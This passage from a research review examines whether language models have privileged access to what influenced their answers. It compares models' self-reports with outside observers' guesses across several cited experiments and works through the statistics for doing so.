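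For two of these studies, Morris and colleagues recruited observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy. The observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 below the participants' own. In the 1977 paper, observers did as well as the subjects with only a one-line description to go on. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two results. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, a table of labelled features makes it fairly easy to notice what one is using.

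They suggest that the participants had privileged access, "plausibly" through introspection, but don't claim to have proved it. Someone who remembers earlier decisions about housing, or knows that they hate small rooms, might describe their own choices better than a stranger could without observing any mental process. Two checks count against this explanation. Observers who resembled their participant in traits such as age and background were no more accurate than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films didn't describe their own choices better.

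The study's definition of the right answer is another reason for caution. The researchers calculated each person's "actual" weights from the same choices that the observers saw, so anyone who ran the same calculation would have got a perfect score. The observers therefore had enough information but could not extract it by eye from 100 decisions. That rules out privileged access under the strict definition of Aoki and colleagues, but perhaps not under that of Song and colleagues, which takes into account how much computation is needed.

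### Scoring a model against an observer

The *self-advantage* is the accuracy of a model's report about itself minus the accuracy of an outside observer. For a focus report, both scores must use the same cases and the same measurements of information use. The example below uses invented figures for a large set of e-mails like the one with two deadlines. In each e-mail, removal identifies one of the two sentences as the one the model used, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

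Suppose the model names the right sentence 52% of the time and the observer 51%. Both scores are close to chance, so there is no sign that the model can report what it used. It might still have a trace that it fails to express, as in Ferrara's experiments. If the model and the observer pick the same wrong sentences far more often than by chance, they are probably following the same theory.

If the scores are 96% and 95%, the self-advantage is again one percentage point, but for a different reason. The cases are too easy, and a model with perfect access to its own focus could hardly have gained a larger lead. Researchers then need cases in which outsiders have little to go on. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) takes this approach with decisions. The researchers taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose according to randomly generated weights and then asked for those weights in a fresh conversation.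 As *Self-Interpretability* points out, general knowledge of what people prefer would be useless, and the models couldn't see their earlier choices. Reported and learned weights still correlated at around 0.5. (This concerns learned preferences, and a report of focus on a particular text could work quite differently.)

A score of 80% for the model against 55% for the observer supports privileged access, because the model knew something that the observer didn't. But the model could also have scored higher because it read more carefully or knew more about how models of its kind behave. Or it could have used *self-simulation*, answering a question about its own behaviour by running the computation that would produce that behaviour and describing the result. A model that repeated its original reading of the e-mail might find the right sentence this way without having kept any record of its earlier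 focus.

The observer can also be more accurate than the model, for example by 75% to 60%. Similarly, GPT-4o cited the sources of Llama's outputs more accurately than Llama did. Such a result doesn't rule out access or a self-model, because a model with a little private information can still be less accurate than an observer that is much better at inference. The useful test is whether adding the model's report to the observer's guess improves the prediction.

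### Holding the observer's guess fixed

A partial correlation measures exactly this. Suppose that for every sentence in a collection of texts there are three numbers: how heavily the model says it relied on the sentence (R), how heavily an observer guesses that it did (O), and how much the model used it according to removal (U). The correlation between report and use, with the observer's guess held fixed, is

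r(R,U | O) = [r(R,U) − r(R,O) · r(O,U)] / √{[1 − r(R,O)²] · [1 − r(O,U)²]}

The product in the numerator is the correlation between report and use that one would expect if they were related only through what the observer's guess captures. Let report and use correlate at 0.70, observer and use at 0.65, and report and observer at 0.90. Then

(0.70 − 0.90 × 0.65) / √[(1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.4225)] = 0.115 / 0.331 ≈ 0.35

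The self-advantage is only 0.05 here, yet the correlation between report and use is still 0.35 after controlling for the observer's guess. The report therefore accounts for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in use that the guess leaves unexplained. This partial correlation can be positive even when the guess correlates with use more strongly than the report does. For example, it is 0.42 when the correlations are 0.60 between report and use, 0.65 between guess and use, and 0.50 between report and guess.

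The formula removes only what this particular observer managed to guess, so the remainder isn't necessarily a measure of privileged access. If the observer reads carelessly, some of it may come from public evidence the observer missed.

The example above could arise in just this way. Let P stand for what the public text reveals about use, and suppose that both the model and the observer are estimating P, with unrelated errors and no private information. If P correlates 0.711 with use, 0.985 with the model's report and 0.914 with the observer's guess, multiplying these in pairs gives the three correlations in the example:

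- report and use: 0.985 × 0.711 ≈ 0.70
- observer and use: 0.914 × 0.711 ≈ 0.65
- report and observer: 0.985 × 0.914 ≈ 0.90

So a model with no privileged access could leave a remainder of 0.35 by reading a little more reliably than the observer.

Averaging the guesses of many observers helps because their unrelated errors cancel out. With ten observers like the one in this example, the remainder falls from 0.35 to about 0.09 and the self-advantage disappears. With a hundred, the remainder is about 0.01. If the model had a private source of information about its focus, the remainder would level off above zero however many observers the researchers added. How the remainder changes as the group grows is therefore more informative than any single value.

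Pooling guesses doesn't remove errors that the observers share. If the model relies on headings and all the observers overlook them, the average guess will miss their influence too, even though anyone can read the headings. A mixed group of people and unrelated models reduces this risk. Sampling the model's own report several times also keeps the comparison fair, since otherwise averaging reduces random errors only in the observers' guesses.

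### Choosing an observer

What a lead over an observer means depends on what the observer has in common with the model.

| Observer | What it shares with the model | What else could explain a lead for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The public text | The person reads less carefully or knows little about how language models behave |
| A different model | The public text and much general knowledge | The two models differ in ability, training and habits |
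| A sibling model, with the same design and most of the same training | The public text, similar reading ability and similar habits | Only one of them received some part of the training |
| The same model reading the transcript | The public text, all its abilities and nearly all its internal states | The model answers differently when a question is about "you" |

People are a natural choice of observer when the question is what a typical reader would notice, but they are slow and might never suspect that a model favours the last of two identical sentences. Using a second model as the observer, called *cross-model prediction*, makes it practical to collect thousands of guesses and average over several models. A classifier trained on the input text alone can also serve as an observer, and it may find patterns that both people and language models would miss.

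Comparing a model with a sibling makes a lead easier to interpret, because better reading is a less likely explanation, but it makes a tie harder to interpret. A sibling that processes text in almost the same way could detect which sentence affected its own answer and infer that the same sentence affected the original model's answer. Its success would then depend on access to itself, so it would be weak evidence against such access in the original model. Experiments that compare a model only with its sibling could therefore miss a real ability.

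The problem is most severe when the observer is an exact copy. Researchers might give a fresh instance of the same model the e-mail, the question and the answer, describe them as another system's work, and ask which sentence that system had relied on. This controls for ability and knowledge. But in a standard transformer, the vectors for each token depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point, so a copy that reads exactly the same sequence computes the same keys and values again, apart from small rounding differences. This holds even if the original chose its words partly at random, because the transcript records which words it chose.

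Any trace of focus in the original's key-value cache is therefore also in the copy's. If the remark about another system comes after the transcript, the transcript's vectors are identical in both. If it comes before, every later token can attend to it and the vectors change, though much of the processing will probably stay similar. If the original and the copy do equally well, both may be inferring the answer from the text, or both may be reading the same internal trace. If the original does better, the most likely reason is the wording of the question, since the two had almost the same information.

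Comparing a model with its copy can still show whether the model treats questions about itself differently from questions about others. The copy is a real outsider only when something that affected the original is missing from the transcript, such as hidden reasoning or a change an experimenter made to the original's internal state while it was answering.

Some controls need no second observer. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists describe with some accuracy how they weigh information in their professional judgements, and suspected that the experts were reciting rules from their training. They suggested asking the experts for their weights before they saw any cases, or asking what weights an average colleague would use. Researchers could also ask a model which part of an e-mail it would rely on before showing it the e-mail, and count only how much more accurate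 its later report is.

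## Do models predict themselves better than other models do?

Several experiments have compared a model's statements about itself with other models' guesses. The statements are about what the model would answer, which sentences it assigns high probability, or how random its choice of words is. None of these experiments measures focus, but they can still show whether language models have any advantage in predicting themselves, and how hard it is to tell where such an advantage comes from.

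### Training two models on the same behaviour

Later work builds on an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, what would be the second character of the model's response if someone asked it to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji"? The researchers then gave the model the list in a separate conversation. If it continued with "Togo", the right answer was "o". They asked for a feature of the response because a model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical framing and continue the list. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

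At first, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. On six kinds of task absent from the training data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%.

They also trained GPT-4o on the examples about Llama 70B, and Llama 70B on the examples about GPT-4o, to test whether another model could learn as much from the same examples. The table shows how often each model was right.

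| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

They ran the pair in both directions because a lead in one direction might only mean that the outsider is worse at the task. Suppose that a predictor's accuracy is the sum of its own ability, the ease of predicting the target, and a bonus s that applies only when a model predicts itself. If A(i, j) is the accuracy of model i at predicting model j, ability and ease cancel out:

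s = ½ [A(1,1) + A(2,2) − A(1,2) − A(2,1)]

For this pair, s is ½ (48.5 + 49.4 − 36.6 − 31.8), or about 15 percentage points. If the effect of unequal ability is roughly additive, it therefore can't explain the result. GPT-4 had a similar lead over GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4, but the lead for GPT-3.5 was only 0.8 points.

### Where the lead could come from

The bonus includes anything that helps a model when it predicts itself. The same training data may help the model it describes more than it helps another model. Llama already has the habits that produced the answers about Llama, while GPT-4o has to learn them from examples. More examples of the same kind don't seem to help, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them. But GPT-4o didn't have the rest of Llama's training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that examples of Llama's behaviour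 are roughly as useful.

Fine-tuning also changes the model, so it isn't obvious which model the predictions describe. The researchers therefore tested each fine-tuned model against its own new behaviour, and trained the outsider on that behaviour too. The conference version of the paper (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) includes a grid comparing every model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The fine-tuned Llama's predictions matched its own behaviour and the original Llama's equally often, at 49%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's predictions matched its own behaviour 50% of the time, but matched the behaviour of the original GPT-4o, which people had been using before, only 40% of the time.

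In the same grid, all nine models that the researchers trained on another model's behaviour gave answers that matched their own behaviour more often than the other model's, although none had received any correct answers about itself. After GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama, its answers matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. After Llama was trained to predict GPT-4o, its answers matched GPT-4o's behaviour 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time.

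The likely explanation is self-simulation. Training on these questions may teach a model to work out internally what it would say and then pick out the second character of that answer. A different model that does this predicts its own answer, so it is right about the target only where the two models agree. Telling it that the questions concern another model doesn't help much. When the researchers replaced "you" with "another model" in the training questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 went from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6% accuracy at predicting itself.

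If this is right, the outsiders in this experiment were poor examples of third-person inference. Their scores partly measure how alike two models are, and an observer that studied its target closely might do better. The models' lead in predicting themselves is good evidence that they can use their own dispositions to answer questions about themselves, but it may overstate how much a better outside observer would miss.

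Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism, and the failures they report fit it well. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. A model that has to reply immediately might compute its next word internally, but computing the third word requires the first two. The models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

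The researchers also tested whether the model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. This changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts too. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-simulation would explain this result, because the altered network produces both the response and the prediction, whereas predictions based on a memorised self-description would have matched the old behaviour more often.

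One test came closer to measuring how information influences an answer. Models had to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so Llama's behavior was predictable, but Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting it.

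### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model may predict its own behaviour best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the earlier experiment didn't control for this. They compared 21 open models without fine-tuning them, ranging from unrelated models to versions of OLMo that differ only in their initial random seed.

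For pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The *direct* preference is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure the *stated* preference, they asked questions such as which of the two was better English, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. They reasoned that if a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its direct preferences better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

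The main analysis excluded sentence pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, leaving 294. Stated and direct preferences each identified the grammatical sentence with high accuracy, but they correlated only weakly, at no more than 0.25 even within one model. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of a near-twin or another model in the same family. The match was significantly weaker only for unrelated models, by 0.03. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also found no special match between a model's stated preferences and its own direct preferences. Some of its texts were nonsense or random words, so the models couldn't agree on those just because they all knew the correct continuation.

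The absence of an extra match is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a model's stated preferences really do come from its own probabilities, plus some random error. Their correlation with another model's direct preferences should then be

r(stated A, direct B) = r(stated A, direct A) × r(direct A, direct B)

If the model matches itself at 0.25 and its probabilities correlate at 0.98 with those of a near-twin, it should match the twin at 0.245. It should match a less similar model, with a correlation of 0.60, at 0.15. The expected match rises in a straight line with the correlation, and the model's match with itself falls on the same line. A model could therefore read its own probabilities noisily and still match itself no better than similarity predicts.

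Another result is clearer evidence against access. After controlling for how similar the models' direct preferences were, Song, Mahowald and Hu found that a model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of unrelated models and members of its own family slightly better than they matched its own, by 0.05. That makes sense if the stated preferences come from a general knowledge of grammar, which fits the probabilities of many models about equally well. A model's perfect similarity to itself would then bring no benefit.

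Also, the questions were about which sentence is better English, and a model has no reason to consult its own probabilities to answer that. The study shows that these models didn't draw on special self-knowledge in a task where ordinary knowledge was enough. This is compatible with Binder and colleagues' finding that models can learn to answer questions explicitly about themselves.

### Guessing one's own temperature

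In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, the source of the thermometer example, the same three researchers and Harvey Lederman tested whether models can report their temperature setting. They had four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low.

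The models almost always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. This looks like third-person inference from the style of the text, and the inference failed because the prompt had changed the style.

A second experiment used sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures (0.5 or less, or 1.5 or more) and compared three conditions:

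- **Self-reflection:** a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response.
- **Same-model prediction:** the same model, in a new conversation, receives the sentence and a description of the request and judges the temperature of whatever model wrote it.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model does this.

Neither self-reflection nor prediction was more accurate than chance, and self-reflection was no better than across-model prediction. The comparison shows no evidence of privileged access, but temperature is also hard for a model to detect. Software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network would have to detect that its text contained less probable words than the ones it had ranked highest. Self-reflection may also have been at a disadvantage because the model generated its answer at the temperature it was judging, which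 made the answer more random in the high-temperature cases, while the predictors always ran at temperature 0.

### A lead without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models can have a self-advantage without fine-tuning. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model must predict a particular word of its own answer, predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote, or write clues that let a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word.

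For each model and task, the researchers compared the model's score at predicting itself with the scores of other models that predicted it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021). Because each model predicts both itself and others, differences in ability tend to cancel out, as they do when pairs are run in both directions. But the paper describes the baseline in two ways, as the average of all the other models and as the average of the best-scoring ones. The second baseline would be much harder to beat. Including weak predictors in the average makes a model's lead over the strongest other predictor look larger than it is.

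The table of scores also leaves the size of the lead unclear. It lists ten models and an extra row, "Self Introspection", without saying how the researchers calculated that row. If it is the average score of models predicting themselves, and the other rows show how well each model predicts in general, the comparison looks like this:

| Task | Self Introspection | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
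| Predicting a word | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predicting a decision after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Identifying the prompt | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Secret word | 94.4% | 95.3% |

On this reading, models were better at predicting their own behaviour but slightly worse at the two tasks that involved inferring a text's source. The overall lead would be less than one point. Almost every model scored above 91% on the secret-word task, so it had little room to show a difference.

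Naphade and colleagues looked more closely at the dilemmas. They had models reason step by step ten times and averaged the probabilities they ended up giving to each option. They compared this result with the model's immediate answer and with its prediction, also immediate, of what it would conclude after reasoning. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

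KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50% in its immediate answer and 80% after reasoning, and predicts that its reasoned answer will be 70%. The divergence from the reasoned answer is 0.19 for the immediate answer and 0.03 for the prediction. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were.

The paper presents this as definitive evidence that models have internal access to their longer-term behaviour. But the comparison doesn't include another model's predictions of GPT-5.2. Another model might also know how careful reasoning usually changes a first reaction to such dilemmas. The prompt also encouraged the model to think about its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", which it could partly know from its training data.

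The researchers also found that in one late layer of another model, Qwen3-32B, attention was more spread out when the model predicted its conclusion than when it answered directly. They measured this themselves rather than asking the model to report it, so the finding isn't about focus reports.

### Does self-simulation count as privileged access?

A model that simulates its own answer uses its own network, which an outside reader lacks unless they can run the model. Song and colleagues' definition deals with this by requiring a report to beat only those outside methods that need no more computation. Slower hardware doesn't count against the third party, since the limit is on computation.

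For example, suppose that in the question about the next country, the list and its instruction take up 20 tokens and the hypothetical framing adds 25. The model has to process 45 tokens to predict the second character of its answer. A third party can run the model on the original 20 tokens, read "Togo", and pick out the "o". This takes less computation and is almost always right, because the researchers determined the correct answer in the same way. The model's self-predictions are about 49% accurate, so they clearly fail the test. Binder and colleagues concede in the first version of their paper that one could simply run the model.

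The result could be different for long outputs. If a story takes 1,000 tokens, a third party may need to generate hundreds of them to find out the main character's name. A model that could name the character immediately would use much less computation, and might satisfy the criterion if no other method did as well with so little. The models in *Looking Inward* failed at this kind of prediction. Predicting the outcome of a long chain of reasoning, as in the ethical dilemmas, is more promising because a short prediction could replace the reasoning. The model's self-predictions would still have to be better than equally short predictions by other models.

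The criterion needs a rule about which uses of the model count as outside methods. The rule must exclude asking the model the same question and copying its reply, because no self-report could be more accurate than its own copy. It must still count running the model on an ordinary prompt, or self-simulation would too easily qualify as introspection. Song and colleagues explicitly adopt this second requirement. In their view, a model that prompts itself and infers its temperature from the resulting text doesn't introspect, because an outsider could do the same.

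For focus reports, finding out which of five sentences a model used takes about five extra runs, each with one sentence removed, while asking the model a follow-up question takes only one short reply. Removal would therefore usually need too much computation to count as a rival to the model's own report, although it would still supply the correct answer. The relevant rivals would be another model that reads the transcript once, or a linear probe, which needs very little computation once trained.

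Self-simulation is also less useful for reporting focus. Simulating the answer "14 March" gives the model the date but not the sentence it came from. To identify the sentence, the model would have to simulate its answer with each sentence removed in turn and compare the results. The models that Javadov and colleagues tested were often wrong about what they would answer with part of their input missing, which suggests they can't do this reliably.

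### Adapting the designs to focus

Researchers could apply the cross-training design to the e-mails with two deadlines. They would remove sentences to measure which one each model had used, then train one model to predict its own results and a second model to predict the first model's results. Both would see the e-mail and the answer. (The next section covers training models to explain which inputs influenced them.) The researchers would also have to check whether the second model had learned to predict the first. If its guesses matched its own use of the sentences better than the first model's, it would be predicting itself, as the second models in *Looking Inward* seem to have done.

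The comparison with near-twins would need to measure how strongly each model used each sentence, instead of sentence probabilities, and to ask about the model rather than the text. It would be most informative where near-twins give the same answer but depend on different sentences. Reports that matched these differences would be hard to explain by general knowledge or by similarity between the models.

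The three conditions of the temperature study would be the easiest to adapt. A model would report its focus right after answering, and a fresh copy and other models would each judge the same transcript. All should run at the same temperature, on e-mails where at least one condition beats chance. A tie between the model and its copy wouldn't rule out access, because they share nearly all their internal states.

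Introspect-Bench shows how to compare many models without training them, but its prompt-identification task involves identifying which input led to a text. Testing focus would need a new task that involves identifying which part of a known input the model had used. The researchers should also report each observer's score separately, so that readers can see whether the model beat the best observer or only the average one.

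The changed-behaviour test may be the most useful to adapt. Researchers could take a model that usually depends on the last of two matching sentences and fine-tune it to depend on the first, using only e-mails and answers that never mention focus. They would have to use removal to confirm the change on new e-mails. If the model's reports also switched to the first sentence, they couldn't come from a fixed belief about what models like it usually rely on. Rereading the e-mail wouldn't explain the switch either, because both sentences would still give the same date.

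## Do models know better than outsiders what influenced their answers?

Two experiments come closest to comparing focus reports with outsiders' guesses. In one, a model predicts how its answer would change if part of the input were missing. In the other, researchers teach a model to weigh the features of an option in an arbitrary way and then ask it for the weights. In both, models could give accurate reports, and in the first, each model was clearly more accurate about itself than another model with the same training was.

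### Taking away a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B" to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They recorded how a *target* model answered with and without the hint. Then they trained an *explainer* model to predict, from the question and the hint, whether the target's answer would change without the hint and what it would then be. The first part of the prediction is almost a focus report, since it indicates whether the answer depended on a particular part of the input.

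The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right.

| Explainer | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about two thirds. After training, each model explained its own answers better than the other model could. The formula from the previous section, which cancels out differences in ability, gives a bonus of ½ (83.4 + 63.8 − 58.1 − 56.7), or about 16 percentage points. This is close to the 15 points calculated from Binder and colleagues' figures for models predicting their own responses.

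Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But a gap of this size could also arise if the model works out its own answers, or if it is more similar to the target than the other model is.

### Simulating the answer without the hint

The explainer never saw the target's answer, which an outsider would see in any ordinary conversation. This puts an outsider at a disadvantage, because a model that explains itself can make up for the missing answer by simulating itself. An outsider who knew that Qwen had answered "D" despite a hint for "B" could infer that the hint probably hadn't mattered.

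The model may also be able to work out what it would have said without the hint. The hint comes after the question, so the model computes the same vectors for the question whether or not a hint follows, and it could use them to reach its original answer.

An explainer can score high using only Qwen's unhinted answer. Li and colleagues chose the hinted option at random from four, so about a quarter of the hints should match that answer and can hardly change it. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 67% of the test questions, which leaves only about 8% where Qwen kept its unhinted answer despite a hint toward a different one. An explainer that had the unhinted answer and assumed Qwen always follows hints would therefore be right about 92% of the time.

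The trained Qwen named its unhinted answer correctly in 90.6% of cases. If its mistakes were unrelated to whether it followed the hint, this rule would give it a score of 0.906 × 0.92, or about 83%, almost exactly its actual 83.4%. Llama named Qwen's unhinted answer in 71.6% of cases, so the same rule would give it about 66%. This would explain about 17 of the 25 points between the two explainers. Qwen could therefore have achieved its score without any record of how much it had attended to the hint, though the calculation doesn't prove that it used the rule.

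When Llama was the target, the researchers used a different hint: "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B." Removing it changed Llama's answer in 37% of the test questions, about half of those in which the hint should have disagreed with Llama. The explainer therefore can't assume that Llama always follows the hint, and has to tell when the hint made a difference. This yes-or-no judgment was scored from 0 to 100, with equal weight given to changed and unchanged answers. Llama scored 74.2 on itself, and Qwen scored 71.3 on Llama. When Qwen was the target, Qwen scored 87.0 and Llama scored 70.5.

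So the lead was much smaller in the case closer to a test of focus. That smaller lead may understate Llama's advantage, because Li and colleagues found Llama to be the weaker explainer overall. Even so, most of this experiment's evidence for privileged access comes from the questions where self-simulation and a simple assumption would work well.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes self-simulation more plausible. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints influenced its answers, with an extra training term to keep its other behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still drifted a little. The training examples described the old behaviour, but when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time.

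Guo and colleagues then trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour instead, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's behaviour, although their accuracy for Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers also swapped internal vectors between questions. The places where this changed the answer tended to be those where it changed the explanation (a correlation of 0.89). One would expect these results if the model answers questions about hints by running much of the computation that produces its answers.

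It also raises the possibility that the Llama trained to explain Qwen was partly explaining itself, as the outsiders in *Looking Inward* seem to have done. That Llama scored 58.1%, not far above the 53% a model would get by describing Llama instead of Qwen, if the two papers' questions are comparable. However, Li and colleagues' training didn't include the extra term, and when Guo and colleagues left it out, the explanations matched the training examples better than they matched the model's own behaviour.

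### Similar models explain each other well

The other possible source of the gap is similarity, and another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much it can matter. They took directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors, each active for a certain kind of text, such as city names. They inserted one direction at a time into an explainer's input and trained the explainer to describe the kind of text that direction is active for. They also tested the explainers on whole internal vectors, which they had not been trained on. In the table, higher scores are better, and similarity is how closely the explainer's internal vectors match the target's on the same text.

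| Explainer | Similarity to the target | Score on new directions | Score on whole vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same design and similar training, did about as well as the target. On whole vectors, scores fell steadily as models became less similar to the target. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the small models of its own family, even though it had a layer trained in advance to translate the target's vectors into its own. When that layer started out untrained, the model scored 12.6 on whole vectors instead of 33.8.

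All the explainers received the same vector, so none had information the others lacked. They differed in how easily they could interpret it, and models similar to the target had an advantage. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its chat version explained it better than it explained itself, by 57.1 to 43.5. Li and colleagues count the success of such close relatives as part of the pattern of privileged access. But their hypothesis was that a model explains its own computations more accurately than other models do, which was not true in these cases.

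Similar explainers also need less training data to approach their final scores. With 0.8% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. A similar explainer's lead after a fixed amount of training may therefore partly reflect how much the outsider still had to learn.

The hint experiment compared only Qwen and Llama, so it can't separate access from similarity. Qwen's lead over an unrelated model isn't enough to establish access. A sibling of Qwen would probably answer many of the questions without a hint the same way. If it agreed with Qwen on 88% of them (an invented figure) and assumed that Qwen always follows hints, it would score about 81%, only slightly below Qwen's 83.4%. A tie with such a sibling wouldn't rule out access, for the reasons given earlier.

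In a third experiment, explainers predicted what would happen to the target's answer if the researchers replaced the internal vector at one word with a vector from another sentence. Qwen scored 64.0% on itself, and Llama scored 54.1% on Qwen. Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers trained it without showing it the replacement vector, so it could predict most outcomes from the text and its familiarity with how it responds.

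### When the outsider can read the answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same two model families but removed some of these advantages. They looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program could produce in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. The names had caused the error, though they don't affect what the program does.

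They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given prompt edit would change a target model's behaviour. The predictor saw a transcript that included the target's response and only had to answer yes or no, so it didn't need to produce the response to the edited prompt. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outsider, read the same transcripts and predicted the trained models' behaviour about as well as they did, without any training for the task. Its AUROC was within 0.03 of theirs.

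This supports the idea that the gap in the hint experiment came from what the explainers had to work out, not from access to what had influenced the answer. But the cases may have favoured outsiders. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, came up with the edits, so they covered causes that an outside reader could suspect. The researchers also left out cases where the output changed for no apparent reason, though they say including them doesn't alter their main conclusions. If a model sometimes has private information about what influenced its answer, that information would be most useful in the cases that no outsider would think to test.

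*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen models explain their own behaviour rather than each other's. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found evidence that models do know better. The researchers had other models predict a model's behavior, using either its own explanation of an answer or an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The predictions were better with the model's own explanation, even when the other explanation came from a stronger model. But since the other explanations always came from different families, similarity could again be responsible. A model's explanation may also reveal habits and beliefs that carry over to related questions, without accurately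 describing what led to that particular answer.

The training examples in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) are even closer to focus reports. Each example gives the one word that most influenced a model's prediction, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". Researchers could train a sibling of that model and an unrelated model on the same examples, then compare all three on sentences where the most influential word isn't the one a reader would choose.

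### Preferences that common sense gets wrong

In *Self-Interpretability*, researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences to block the learned-prior route, in which a model reports what usually matters.

The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100. A character preferred the option with the higher score:

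score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height, and that two condos are equal in everything else. One has values of 0.9 and 0.5 for these attributes, so they add −54 + 20 = −34 to its score. The other has values of 0.2 and 0.3, which add −12 + 12 = 0. Macbeth takes the second condo, although it is smaller and has lower ceilings. Common sense would have predicted the opposite.

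The researchers trained the models on 5,000 choices, 50 per character, none of which mentioned the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers gave the models a pair of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without saying which option they would choose. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights the models used.

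| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
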